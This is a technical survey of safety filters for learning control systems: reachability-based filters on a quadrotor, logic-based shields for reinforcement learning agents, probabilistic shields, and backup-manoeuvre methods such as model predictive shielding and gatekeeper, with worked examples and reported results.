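The guarantee assumes that the filter has the drone's true state, which motion-capture cameras supplied in these experiments. It also assumes that d stays in its range, that the grid values are close to the true V, and that the filter switches the instant V reaches zero.

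### Learning to fly from free fall

For the first flight, Fisac and colleagues gave the drone a reference height that jumped between 1.5 m and 0.1 m. The task policy computed the thrust as a weighted sum of quantities such as the errors in height and speed, and the learning algorithm adjusted the weights. All the weights started at zero, so the policy's first command was zero thrust, and the drone fell.

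With the illustrative numbers above, a drone dropped from 1.5 m reaches V = 0 after 0.28 s, when it is still 1.1 m up. In the real flight, the filter commanded full thrust at the boundary, and the drone stopped falling and hovered a little above the floor. For the next few seconds it chattered like the car in the braking example, as one would expect when the real drone brakes harder than the model's worst case.

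After about 40 s, the policy could make the drone climb towards the reference, and it kept control for longer. By 60 s the drone was roughly following the reference, and the filter overrode the policy only during the steep descents. The drone never crashed, although its policy began with no skill.

The filter did slow the learning down. The algorithm was *on-policy*, meaning that it learned from the results of its own commands, so it gained nothing useful while the backup was flying. Akametalu and colleagues had already tried to remedy this by adding the term −γ log V, where γ is a small weight, to the objective that the algorithm minimises. The term grows without limit as V approaches zero, so the policy learns to keep away from the boundary. In a simulation of a cart that swings up a pole on a track one metre long, the policy learned the task faster with the extra term and the filter intervened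 less. However, Fisac and colleagues wanted a framework that works with any learning algorithm unmodified, and this remedy requires adding V to the algorithm's objective.

### Estimating the missing force

The range of ±1.5 m/s² was deliberately wide, and a wider range shrinks M, so the researchers estimated d from flight data. The computer subtracted the model's predicted acceleration from the drone's actual acceleration to get a measurement of d at that height and speed.

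A *Gaussian process* turns such scattered measurements into an estimate for every state. It is a probability distribution over functions, and it rests on the assumption that d takes similar values at similar states. In the version used here, the covariance between d at two states is

σ² · exp(−r²/2),

where σ is the typical size of d and r is the distance between the states, measured in units of a length scale. For each state, the process gives a mean and a standard deviation, which is small near the data and large far away from them.

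Suppose that σ is 1 m/s², the measurement noise is 0.3 m/s², and the drone has measured d once, getting 0.8 m/s². Before the measurement, the 95% range for d was −1.96 to 1.96 m/s² at every state. After it, the range is 0.17 to 1.30 m/s² at the measured state and −1.15 to 2.04 m/s² one length scale away. Three length scales away, the range has barely changed.

Fisac and colleagues used the 95% range at each grid point as the opponent's new range and solved the game again. With two state variables, the whole update took about 2 s, so they could run it during the flight.

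The guarantee also becomes probabilistic. According to Schoellig and colleagues, the designer must supply a Gaussian process with a prior mean, a covariance function and a noise model, and the safety claims it supports hold with some probability. The 95% applies to each state separately, so the chance that the range is right at every state along the boundary of M is lower. How much lower depends on how strongly the values of d at those states are correlated.

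### Checking the model in flight

A second line of defence uses more than the sign of V. The argument about the boundary V = 0 also applies to any higher contour. If the drone is at a state with V = 0.5 m, for instance, the optimal safe action can stop it from crossing the contour V = 0.3 m. The assumed range of d therefore only has to be right along one contour between the drone and the edge of M, provided that the backup takes over before the drone reaches that contour. Nobody can tell in advance which contour that is, so the filter has to act at the first sign that the model is failing.

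Akametalu and colleagues measured how close d came to the edge of its predicted range with a margin that is 1 in the middle of the range, 0 at the edge and negative outside. With a range of ±1.5 m/s², a measured d of 1.3 gives a margin of 0.13 and a d of 1.4 gives 0.07. When the margin fell below 0.1, the filter raised its switching level from zero to the value of V at the current state. This kept the permitted region smaller until the computer had produced a new model.

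Fisac and colleagues used a probability instead. As new measurements change the estimate of d, the computer works out how much of the new distribution still lies inside the old 95% range. If the mean moves by one standard deviation, the figure drops from 95% to 83%, and if it moves by two, to 48%. The backup takes over when the figure falls below a threshold the designer picks, and returns control once it recovers. They also derived a stronger check, which estimates the probability that the range holds along an entire contour and so bounds the chance of staying safe forever. But the numerical methods of the time could handle only about 25 points at once, and the check took a lot of computation for a robot in flight, so the drones checked only their current state. This guarantees, with the stated probability, that V isn't falling at that moment, which is much weaker than a guarantee for the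 whole flight.

Fisac and colleagues' second flight shows why a learned model needs a check. The policy started with hand-tuned weights, and the filter started with the usual range of ±1.5 m/s² for d. The computer estimated d from the first 10 s of data and switched to a new safe set at 12 s. That set was too large because the new range, based on so few measurements, was inaccurate. Soon the measured d kept approaching the edge of the range, and the backup repeatedly lifted the drone instead of letting it follow the reference down. An update based on 20 s of data produced a set between the first two in size, and the check did not trigger again. The drone later flew safely through states outside its original safe set, so the first guess had been more cautious than necessary.

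Akametalu and colleagues also tested a model that was wrong from the start, with an assumed range of d ten times narrower than in their previous experiment. They flew the same task with and without the check. The drone hit the ground twice in succession without the check. With it, the filter detected the mismatch at once and kept raising its switching level until the drone reached the state with the highest V on the grid, where it stayed until the computer had built a better model. The theorem did not cover this case, since the measured d was already outside the assumed range, but the retreat still worked.

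In their third flight, Fisac and colleagues added wind. They used a lighter drone, the Hummingbird, with an assumed range of ±2 m/s² that easily covered its normal model error. After about 45 s they switched on a fan on the floor that blew sideways and slightly upwards, so the airflow was stronger near the ground. The drone used part of its thrust to hold its position against the wind, which disturbed its vertical motion in a way the model didn't include. Without the check, the drone hit the ground repeatedly. With the check, the backup took over when the disturbance appeared near the floor, and the drone stayed out of the affected region for the rest of the flight.

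The evidence for the simpler check, which Fisac and colleagues call strong, comes from one flight with the check and one without, in fairly favourable conditions. The wind grew stronger towards the floor, so a descending drone met weaker wind first. A check based on measured forces can't react to a sudden gust until it arrives. Full thrust is also the right response near a floor for almost any d, so the backup didn't depend on the part of the model that had failed. On a machine whose safe action depends on finer details, a wrong model could make the backup itself dangerous.

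### When a sampled filter must switch

The rule of switching at V = 0 assumes that the filter can switch at any instant, but Akametalu and colleagues' controller ran only 30 times a second. The drone therefore needs an extra margin, like the braking car. If it is falling at 2 m/s and the policy may cut the thrust between checks, the filter must switch at a height of 88 cm rather than 57 cm, a large difference in a room 2.8 m high.

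Engineers often deal with the delay by switching at some small positive V that they tune by hand. In September 2026 Borquez (2026), in *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion*, replaced the guess with a second reachability calculation. It treats all the states with V ≤ 0 as the new failure set and looks ahead by one control interval, Δt. In the first game the controller fought the disturbance. In the second, both push towards failure, because the task policy might propose anything:

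V_Δt(x) = min over d, min over u, of the lowest V(x(t)) for t from 0 to Δt.

The filter switches when V_Δt, rather than V, reaches zero. Ordinary reachability software can solve this problem with one sign reversed.

Borquez tested the idea on a simulated car that drove at a constant 0.3 m/s through an enclosure with four round obstacles. The task policy was designed to ignore the obstacles, and the filter had the exact state and model. Borquez ran each setting 100 times.

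| Time between updates | Safe runs, switching at V = 0 | Safe runs, switching at V_Δt = 0 | Median depth of collision, V = 0 | Median depth of collision, V_Δt = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 11 | 67 | 15.7 mm | 7.5 mm |
| 0.2 s | 5 | 82 | 27.8 mm | 5.7 mm |
| 0.3 s | 6 | 85 | 35.7 mm | 16.3 mm |
| 0.4 s | 6 | 86 | 46.1 mm | 12.1 mm |

A standard least-restrictive filter with a perfect model thus failed to prevent a collision in about nine of ten runs, only because it acted at intervals rather than continuously. The expanded set prevented most of these collisions, but they still occurred in 14% to 33% of runs.

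Borquez states a proposition that the expanded set guarantees safety, but acknowledges in the results that it doesn't. The gap is the proof's assumption that the backup can keep the car out of danger if it takes over in time. The backup also has to hold each command for a full interval, whereas V is computed as if it could steer continuously. The grid may also have contributed, since its points were 2 cm apart and half of the remaining collisions at each setting were less than about 1.6 cm deep.

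Oddly, the expanded filter did better with slower updates, which Borquez attributes to extra caution. The calculation allows for a car that heads for the nearest obstacle during the whole interval between updates, which is about 3 cm of travel at 0.1 s and 13 cm at 0.4 s. The actual policy seldom did this, and the unused distance made up for other errors, which accounts for some of the improvement in safety.

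### Why the drone learned only to go up and down

A quadrotor's full motion has twelve state variables: three for position, three for orientation, and the rate of change of each. Fisac and colleagues used only two, and left sideways motion to a conventional onboard controller, because the grid grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 points per variable, n variables need 100ⁿ points, and the computer must update all of them in every pass.

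| State variables | Grid points | Memory at 8 bytes per value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁴ | 80 kilobytes |
| 4 | 10⁸ | 800 megabytes |
| 6 | 10¹² | 8 terabytes |
| 12 | 10²⁴ | 8 trillion terabytes |

This growth is called the curse of dimensionality. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes that even the six-variable figure leaves out the table of safe actions and any extra time layers. According to *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), grid methods can handle only about five or six variables in practice, and even small problems take seconds to minutes. That is too slow for a robot that discovers obstacles as it moves, because each new obstacle changes the failure set and therefore V.

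*Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (2026) reports that computing V for a six-variable vehicle model took over 115 hours on a powerful computer and filled 2.4 gigabytes, even after the grid was made coarser. At 8 bytes per value, that is only about 26 grid points per variable. The paper proposes a planner that calculates, while driving, where a handful of candidate commands could take the vehicle, without using V. In a simulated race with a three-variable model, it was 6% slower than a planner that had V available.

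*Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026) presents a real-time solver for graphics processors. Such processors shorten the calculation but do not reduce the memory it needs, as *HJ-Gauss* (2026) points out. *HJ-Gauss* replaces the grid with random samples of the machine's possible paths, so that memory grows in proportion to the number of variables. Fisac and colleagues suggest splitting a machine into loosely connected parts and solving a small game for each.

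A neural network can also replace the table of V. *Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (2026) trains one network over a range of operating conditions. When conditions change, the filter passes the new ones to the network instead of solving the game again.

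## Shields built from logical rules for simulated agents

The quadrotor's filter enforced a rule against entering certain states, but many safety rules concern a sequence of events. For example, a valve that has just opened must stay open for three seconds, or a submarine that picks up a diver must surface within 30 steps. A *shield* is a safety filter that a computer builds from a finite model of the environment and such a rule written in logic. Computer scientists proposed shields in 2015 for conventional digital systems. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, applied them to reinforcement learning agents, so that an agent could explore while obeying the rule from its first step.

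### From a rule to a game

Their running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The task policy opens and closes the inflow valve and must learn which water levels keep the heating bill low. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, and the outflow is 0 to 1 litre a second. The tank must never overflow or run dry. The valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

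The designer writes the rule in *linear temporal logic*, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step". With one step per second, the part of the rule about closing the valve is

G((open ∧ X closed) → (XX closed ∧ XXX closed)).

Once the valve closes, it must stay closed for at least three steps. A program translates this rule into an *automaton*, a machine with finitely many states that reads events one at a time and moves to an error state when the rule is broken. For the valve, the automaton only has to track the current setting and how long it must still last. The method covers rules whose violation can always be detected after finitely many steps. "The tank never overflows" is such a rule, but "the tank is full at some point" isn't, because there is always time left to fill it.

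A second automaton, the *abstraction*, describes what the environment might do. The tank's level rises by 0, 1 or 2 litres each second while the valve is open and falls by 0 or 1 litre while it is closed. The abstraction contains no probabilities and nothing about heating. It must include everything the real tank can do and may include more.

The program combines the two automata into a game in which the controller picks the valve setting and an opponent picks the flow, as the opponent picked the disturbance for the quadrotor. The *winning region* is the set of states from which the controller can obey the rule forever, whatever the opponent does. It is the maximal safe set of the finite model. The shield permits every action that is certain to reach a state in the winning region, so it is least-restrictive relative to the abstraction. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that for every blocked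 action, some environment that fits the abstraction would make the action risky no matter what the agent did next.

### A tank small enough to solve by hand

The game for the 100-litre tank has 602 states. The calculation for an 8-litre tank with the same rule fits in a small table. Levels 1 to 7 are allowed, and the valve has six possible conditions. The program starts with every state that breaks no rule. It then deletes each state from which the controller can't guarantee reaching one of the remaining states, and repeats this until nothing changes.

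| Valve | Levels at the start | After pass 1 | After pass 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, must stay open 2 s more | 1–7 | 1–5 | 1–3 |
| Open, must stay open 1 s more | 1–7 | 1–5 | 1–5 |
| Open, free to close | 1–7 | 1–7 | 1–7 |
| Closed, must stay closed 2 s more | 1–7 | 2–7 | 3–7 |
| Closed, must stay closed 1 s more | 1–7 | 2–7 | 2–7 |
| Closed, free to open | 1–7 | 1–7 | 1–7 |

Pass 1 deletes levels 6 and 7 where the valve must stay open, because the tank can gain 2 litres. It also deletes level 1 where the valve must stay closed, because the tank can lose a litre. Pass 2 deletes more levels from each row with two seconds to wait, because the system moves next to the row with one second to wait, where fewer levels are left. Pass 3 deletes nothing, so the 33 remaining states are the winning region.

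The permitted actions follow from the table. Opening the valve raises the level by up to 2 litres and leads to the top row, so the shield allows it only at level 1. Closing the valve lowers the level by up to 1 litre and leads to the fourth row, so the shield allows it only at level 4 or above. In the 100-litre tank, the same calculation allows opening up to level 93 and closing from level 4, the limits that Alshiekh and colleagues report. A monitor that looked only one second ahead would still allow opening at level 97, and the tank could overflow a second later.

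With a 7-litre tank, waiting at level 1 with the valve closed may empty the tank, and opening the valve may add 6 litres and fill it. The program therefore deletes that state, then the states that depended on it, until none are left. This means no shield exists for that tank, and the designer finds this out before anything runs.

### Offering safe actions or correcting unsafe ones

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses. *Preemptive* shielding gives the agent a list of safe actions at each step, so the agent must be able to choose from a changing list. *Post-posed* shielding checks the agent's choice and replaces it if it is unsafe, like a switching filter. It also works on a policy that was trained without a shield. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) calls the two versions pre-shields and post-shields. Alshiekh and colleagues refine post-posed shielding by having the agent submit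 a ranking of actions, from which the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one.

When a shield corrects an action, the designer must decide what the agent should learn from it. Suppose the agent tries to open the valve at level 95 and the shield keeps it closed. The agent can record the resulting reward for "closed", the action that took place. For "open", Alshiekh and colleagues consider recording either a punishment, which teaches the agent to avoid the action without an accident, or the same reward that "closed" earned. With the second option, the agent may keep proposing "open" forever, which does no harm while the shield turns it into "closed". The shield must stay on after training in both cases, since even punishment doesn't guarantee that the final policy is free of unsafe actions.

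Not telling the agent about the shield's overrides causes a different problem, because the agent then updates its policy as if it had chosen the safe actions itself. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) points out this problem and proposes a shield that reweights the agent's action probabilities by how likely each action is to be safe. This reweighting is differentiable, so the learning algorithm can take the shield's effect into account.

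Does a shielded agent still learn the best policy? Alshiekh and colleagues' argument treats the environment and the shield together as one *Markov decision process*, a model in which the current state and action fix the probabilities of what happens next. Any algorithm that converges in every such process also converges here, on two conditions:

- The agent must see the shield's internal state, such as the seconds left on the valve. Otherwise the same action at the same water level could have different results for no visible reason. The agent can do without this information if the rule concerns only the present moment and the current observation reveals the abstraction's state.
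- The shield must choose its replacements in a fixed way. It may pick at random, but the probabilities can't change over time.

The agent converges to the best behaviour available with the shield on. This convergence argument has little bearing on deep neural networks, whose training generally has no convergence guarantee even without a shield. A later section covers a separate optimality theorem for filtered learning.

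### Grid worlds, a car, a submarine and the tank

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in four simulated domains, and computing a shield took two seconds or less wherever they give a time.

In a 9×9 grid, a robot had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting walls or staying on a bomb for more than two steps. An unshielded robot with large penalties for unsafe actions never reached the top reward, while the shielded one did. In a 15×9 grid with a moving opponent, the robot found the best route only when it ranked three actions and received no penalty for actions the shield corrected. The shielded robots also tended to learn faster, partly because a correction lets the robot update up to four actions at once, an advantage unrelated to avoiding crashes.

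A deep network learned to drive a simulated car clockwise around a block. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed and learned faster. The shield's only input was which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. The car can move 3 pixels and turn 7.5° per step, so it needs only about 23 pixels to turn away from a wall ahead. A shield with such coarse information probably intervenes earlier than necessary.

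In the Atari game *Seaquest*, the agent steers a submarine that rescues divers. The shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, and kept it from surfacing without a diver while it had enough oxygen. With the shield, the agent scored about the same as without it and never broke the rules. The agent saw only the screen, but the shield read its inputs directly from the simulator, so the test did not cover perception. In the water tank, shielded and unshielded agents both found the best policy, but the shielded agents took much less time.

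These shields needed no grid over the agent's whole state. The computation needed to build a shield depends on the rule and the abstraction, so a shield for *Seaquest* can ignore the sharks if the rule doesn't involve them. If someone can write a small abstraction, this avoids much of the growth in computation that limited the quadrotor's filter to two variables.

### Shields that allow some risk

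A classical shield blocks an action if any run of bad luck could then make a violation unavoidable. Where chance plays a large part, this may block almost every action. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) therefore used probabilities for the opponent's moves instead of assuming the worst case. For the arcade game PAC-MAN, they observed how the ghosts moved in small mazes and used the frequencies to estimate the probability of each move. A *model checker*, a program that computes how likely a model is to break a rule, then calculated each action's risk, which is the chance of an eventual violation if the agent takes that action and acts as safely as possible afterwards.

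Their shield allows action a when

δ · risk(a) ≤ risk of the safest action,

where δ lies between 0 and 1. At δ = 1 only the safest actions pass, and at δ = 0 everything does. At δ = 0.5 the agent may double the minimum risk, so it may accept 2% where the safest action carries 1%, and 40% where the safest carries 20%. At least one action always remains. In PAC-MAN and a simulated warehouse with service robots, the shielded agents performed better than unshielded ones, broke the rule less often, and needed far fewer episodes to learn.

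This approach loses the safety guarantee for the whole run because the shield evaluates each action separately, without accounting for the risks already taken. An agent that accepts a 1% risk of failure at each of 100 steps has a 63% chance of failing at some point.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that no shield can fully fix this. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent into one of two rooms, each with a harmless action and a fatal one, and the rule allows a 50% chance of death. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one of the rooms obeys the rule, but a policy that takes it in both always kills the agent. When the agent chooses the fatal action in the left room, the shield can't determine what the agent would have done in the right one. Blocking the action may therefore interfere with a policy that obeys the rule, while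 never blocking it lets the deadly policy through.

The shield therefore has to assume something about the paths that the agent didn't take. Heck and colleagues' *pessimistic* shield assumes the worst and keeps the overall limit, but in their tests it permitted the same actions as a classical shield. Their *optimistic* shield assumes the best, blocks only a few clearly dangerous actions, and gives a weaker safety guarantee. A *saturated* shield fixes in advance which actions it allows on each path, for instance by allowing the fatal action in the left room and never in the right. It keeps the limit, and permitting anything more would break it. Heck and colleagues use records of past behaviour to approximate such shields more closely step by step, though a permissive one can need very many records.

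Other methods let the agent decide how to distribute risk under a limit on total risk. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), often called ProbShield, has the agent choose both an action and how much risk to allow in each possible next state. If the model is known, the total risk stays under the limit and the reward can come close to the best possible. *ProSh* (2025) uses a learned estimate of risk instead of a known model. Its guarantee allows the total risk to exceed the limit by up to γ/(1 − γ) times the error in that estimate, where γ is the discount factor for future harm. At γ = 0.99 this is 99 times the error, so the guarantee is weak unless the estimate is very accurate.

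### RECREG: learning the backup too

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) describes a method that trains the backup controller alongside the task policy. It handles *regular* safety properties, meaning rules for which a finite automaton can recognise every violation. The automaton's state becomes part of the agent's state, so both policies can use information such as how many steps remain to bring a diver to the surface.

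The backup policy learns to minimise the probability of ever breaking the rule, and a late violation counts as much as an early one. At step t, the shield estimates the risk of taking the proposed action and then following the backup for good. The action passes if this risk is below an allowance εₜ, and the allowances for all steps add up to at most ε. (Recovery RL, an earlier method covered in a later section, judges actions by the risk of the task policy and backup combined, which can make it more cautious.)

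Goodall and Belardinelli state that the chance of a violation then stays below ε, whatever the task policy does. But their proof allows the backup's own risk from the starting state to be as high as ε, without adding that risk to the allowances. Suppose ε is 5% and the backup must first pass through an unavoidable 4.9% danger. If the task policy then takes an action with a permitted risk of 4%, the total risk is 8.7%. The argument supports a limit of 2ε in general, and of ε when there is no risk from the starting state.

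An agent must also learn to stop proposing blocked actions. Early in training, a poor shield may let through a dangerous action that earns a high reward, and the agent may keep proposing it after the shield starts blocking it. To discourage this, RECREG assigns every blocked action a value of zero, which is the lowest possible value if rewards are never negative.

The method has three modes, depending on how much the designer knows. The *exact* mode uses the true probabilities, the *model-based* mode estimates them by counting observed outcomes, and the *model-free* mode learns the risks directly. Results from MiniPacman, a maze with one ghost, one piece of food and 8,124 states, show how much this knowledge matters. The target was to avoid the ghost in 99% of episodes. PPO-Lag is a standard method with a harm budget.

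| Method | Average reward (food = 1) | Episodes without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning, no safety | 0.989 | 39.6% |
| PPO-Lag | 0.978 | 89.1% |
| RECREG, model-free | 0.912 | 89.4% |
| RECREG, model-based | 0.063 | 98.4% |
| ProbShield, known model | 0.966 | 99.3% |
| RECREG, exact | 0.995 | 99.7% |

The shield did not hurt the agent's performance when it had the true probabilities. Without them, the agent either missed the safety target by a wide margin or hardly ever collected the food, and the model-free mode did no better than PPO-Lag. RECREG did better in smaller environments. On Bridge Crossing, a slippery grid with lava, both learned modes stayed safe in 99.8% of episodes against a target of 95% and nearly always reached the goal, while PPO-Lag received no reward.

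The theory helps explain the gap. The guarantee for the model-based mode holds only after the agent has tried every action in every state, including the actions a shield should block. With the MiniPacman settings, the formula gives roughly 260 trillion tries for each action in each state, ignoring a constant factor. This is a worst-case figure, but it means the guarantee doesn't protect the agent while it is still gathering the data.

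For games and robots with too many states for a table, Goodall and Belardinelli combined RECREG with DreamerV3, a program that learns to simulate its environment. Before each action, the shield runs the learned simulator 512 times. In *Seaquest*, where the rule required the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver, the violation rate fell from 0.0018 to 0.00025 and the score didn't drop. In a simulation of a car steering towards goals among hazards, the violation rate fell from 0.084 to 0.004, but the reward fell from 17.4 to 7.6.

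### A shield for continuous motion

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, AAMAS, May 2026) presents a shield for machines that move continuously. The designer supplies a simple backup controller that steers the machine back towards a balance point, and a set of states within which the controller can keep the machine indefinitely. A Gaussian process, the method used to estimate the missing force on the quadrotor, learns how the machine moves.

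Before each action, the shield applies the test for the recoverable set to the state that the action would lead to, with room for uncertainty. Each predicted state is an ellipsoid that should contain the true state with a chosen probability, and the test has to hold for every point in it. A formula gives the ellipsoids, which saves a great deal of simulation. To confirm a risk below one in 100,000 with 99% confidence, random sampling would need about 460,000 runs per decision. (The paper says 46,000, which is the figure for one in 10,000.)

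Goodall and Belardinelli tested the shield on ten tasks, running each five times. With the shield, every task had a measured safety probability of 1 at the end of training. They compared the shield with PPO-Lag and with two versions of model predictive shielding, which the next section covers. Both of those versions received an exact model of the motion and an environment without noise.

| Task | Reward, new shield | Reward, better of the two rival shields | Reward, PPO-Lag | Safety probability, PPO-Lag |
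|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive up a hill without hitting a wall | 91.3 | 85.1 | 73.2 | 0.88 |
| Reach a target past an awkward obstacle | 22.9 | 20.2 | 34.2 | 0.00 |
| Move a cart at a set speed with its pole upright | 30.7 | 65.1 | 171.0 | 0.81 |

The new shield matched or beat the other always-safe methods in most tasks, though some differences were smaller than the variation between runs. On the cart task, it earned less than a fifth as much reward as PPO-Lag, which earned more by sometimes dropping the pole.

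The perfect safety scores come from the end of training. The shielded agents broke the rules earlier, before the Gaussian process had enough data, which is when a learner most needs protection. The tenth task, which used a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper with 11 state variables, showed another weakness. The backup's verified set was so small that the shield intervened at every step. Hopper stayed upright and collected the full survival bonus of 1,000, but the learned policy never controlled it.

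### The model and the world

The main objection to shields is that the proof covers only the abstraction, which may not match the environment. Suppose the water tank's outflow can reach 2 litres a second rather than 1. The shield still allows the valve to close at level 4, and the tank can run dry two seconds later. Correcting the abstraction doesn't help, because water could then leave faster than an open valve is sure to replace it, which makes the winning region empty.

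The construction makes such errors worse. When the tank does something the abstraction rules out, the game moves to what Alshiekh and colleagues call a "paradise state", which counts as a win for the controller from then on. This suits the proof, which only requires the controller to succeed in environments that fit the abstraction. In operation, however, the shield permits every action once its model has failed. A designer could use the same event to trigger an alarm or a cautious backup, much as the quadrotor's filter retreated when its measurements stopped fitting its model.

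Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their approach, but argue that it is unavoidable because without a model nobody can know which actions are unsafe. This is a good reply to anyone hoping for the same guarantee from less information, but it doesn't help engineers judge whether a particular abstraction is right. Their grid-world tests couldn't help either, because those abstractions were exact. A more useful reply is that the abstraction can be small, so engineers can check it far more thoroughly than a full model or a neural network.

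Several researchers have tried to learn the model from data instead. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) applies the game construction to environments whose workings the designer doesn't know. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives each probability a range and uses the whole range in its calculations. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds such ranges from recorded data and assumes the worst values within them. For example, if an action led to a crash in 2 of 100 recorded tries, a 95% bound from Hoeffding's inequality puts the true risk at up to 15.6%. With 200 crashes in 10,000 tries, the bound is 3.4%. A shield with a 5% limit would block the action in the first case and allow it in the second, so the shield becomes less restrictive as the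 data grows.

Ranges deal with uncertain probabilities, but they don't help if the model leaves out something that matters, such as a second ghost. When no action meets the limit, both 2026 methods fall back to allowing the safest action and any others that are nearly as safe, so the limit stops applying when the agent is in the most danger.

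## One backup manoeuvre, three rules for when to use it

A shield needs a finite model of the environment, and the quadrotor's filter needed a grid that grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Engineers can avoid both by starting from a manoeuvre they already trust, such as braking to a standstill. Before each action, the filter simulates this manoeuvre and checks whether it would still bring the machine safely to rest. Auto GCAS, which continually predicts the path its pull-up would take, is an early example.

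Even a trusted backup manoeuvre needs a rule for when to use it. In April 2026, Kim and colleagues compared three such rules, using the same task policy and backup controller for each. Two were switching filters, model predictive shielding and gatekeeper, and the third was a projecting filter, the backup control barrier function. The task policy kept control about three times as often under one rule as under another.

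### Why a simulation can replace the safe set

Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, contrasts simulation with proving safety before the machine starts. A simulation has to cover only the state the machine is about to enter, whereas a proof must cover every state it might reach. For the proof to hold in new surroundings, the state must also include the obstacles' positions, which makes the problem far larger.

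The difference is large even for a cart that balances a pole, which has four state variables. A grid with 100 points per variable has 100 million entries, whereas Bastani's check takes at most 100 simulated steps per decision. When a new obstacle appears, the program includes it in the next simulation. If a check runs out of time, the filter can treat it as failed, which gives the learned policy less freedom without reducing safety.

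Bastani builds the backup from two parts. One part holds the machine at rest, for instance a walking robot standing upright, and this part needs a proof. For the cart, Bastani uses a standard linear feedback controller and computes a region around the upright position, the resting condition S₀, in which the controller should keep the pole up. To prove this, Bastani writes each safety condition as a sum of squares of polynomials, which can't be negative. The proof covers only a polynomial approximation of the cart's motion, which Bastani considers accurate enough for safety to hold in practice.

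The other part is a *recovery policy* that steers the machine into S₀ from elsewhere. It needs no proof, and so can be a neural network, because the filter relies on it only from states where a simulated recovery has succeeded. The states from which it succeeds make up the recoverable set R, so a better recovery policy lets the task policy operate in more states.

### Model predictive shielding: one step, then the backup

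At each update, the filter does the following:

1. It simulates the task policy for one control interval, Δt.
2. From the state this leads to, it simulates the backup for a fixed time T_B.
3. If the whole simulated run stays in the constraint set C and ends in S₀, the filter applies the task policy's action. Otherwise it applies the backup's action.

The opening section's safety argument for switching filters applies here, with R as the safe set. When the test fails, the backup takes one step along a recovery known to work. The machine can still follow the rest of that recovery from its new state, so it stays in R.

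The filter returns control to the learned policy as soon as the test passes, so a running robot that the backup has slowed down can run again without first stopping.

Bastani tested the method on the simulated cart, which had to roll slowly to the right while keeping the pole within 0.15 radians (8.6°) of upright. On runs of 200 steps, the length used in training, the learned policy was safe and travelled further than the shielded version. On runs of 1,000 steps, the learned policy spent almost all its time in unsafe states, while the shielded cart stayed safe throughout. When Bastani removed the recovery policy from the backup, the cart was still safe but hardly moved, because the filter could then certify only states inside S₀.

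The safety argument depends on the machine moving as the simulation predicts. Under random disturbances, each simulation of the same manoeuvre gives a different run, so one successful run is weak evidence that the manoeuvre is safe. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) therefore estimates the set of states that the backup might reach, with a statistical guarantee on the estimate, and requires every state in that set to be safe.

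### Gatekeeper: the longest stretch that still ends safely

Shielding checks only a switch to the backup after one interval, so it can intervene unnecessarily. For example, suppose the car from the opening section can brake at 5 m/s² and there is a slip road 35 m before the wall. Under the task policy, the car is coasting at 20 m/s and is about to take the slip road, which is safe at that speed. The backup brakes but stays on the same road.

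At 40 m from the wall, the shielding test simulates 0.1 s of coasting. This brings the car to 38 m, where it can no longer stop in time, so the filter brakes. The car also couldn't stop in time after 0.2 s of coasting, at 36 m, but after 0.3 s it would be on the slip road with plenty of room to stop. The policy's plan was safe, but shielding rejected it because it tested only whether the car could stop after 0.1 s.

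Agrawal, Chen and Panagou (2022), in *gatekeeper*, made the moment of the switch something for the filter to choose. For a switching time T_S, the candidate run follows the task policy for T_S seconds and then the backup for T_B seconds. It is *valid* if it stays in C and ends in S₀. The filter looks for

T_S* = the largest T_S between 0 and T_H for which the candidate run is valid,

where T_H is the longest stretch it is willing to consider. In practice it tries T_H first and then shortens the stretch by Δt until a candidate passes. While T_S* is positive, the task policy keeps control, and between searches the filter just counts the certified time down. When the time runs out and a new search finds nothing, the backup takes over.

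Checking a run of limited length is enough to ensure safety at all later times, because a valid run ends in S₀, where the backup can stay indefinitely. The search also remains simple for a complicated machine, because the filter chooses only one number.

Agrawal and Panagou (2025), in *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper*, work out how much performance the method can lose. They assign a cost to every deviation from the task policy's plan. Before the switch there is no deviation, so the total cost is

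∫ L dt, from the switching time to the end of the planning period,

where L is the cost per second. No safe plan can cost less than zero, so this integral is also an upper limit on the gap between gatekeeper's plan and the best possible one. The filter can compute it during operation and thereby monitor how much its caution is costing. In a simulated formation flight around obstacles and weapon zones, the search found near-optimal plans in 1% of the time that a general-purpose optimiser needed. Gatekeeper has also flown on a real quadrotor, in one of the hardware experiments that *Enabling Safety for Aerial Robots* (2025) lists.

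The extra freedom depends on the assumption that the task policy will carry out its planned manoeuvre. In the slip-road example, the car passes through points 38 m and 36 m from the wall, where the backup could not save it, and is safe only because it is going to turn off onto the slip road. If the task policy switched to driving straight on at 38 m, the car would crash. Shielding avoids this risk because it allows only states from which the backup works immediately.

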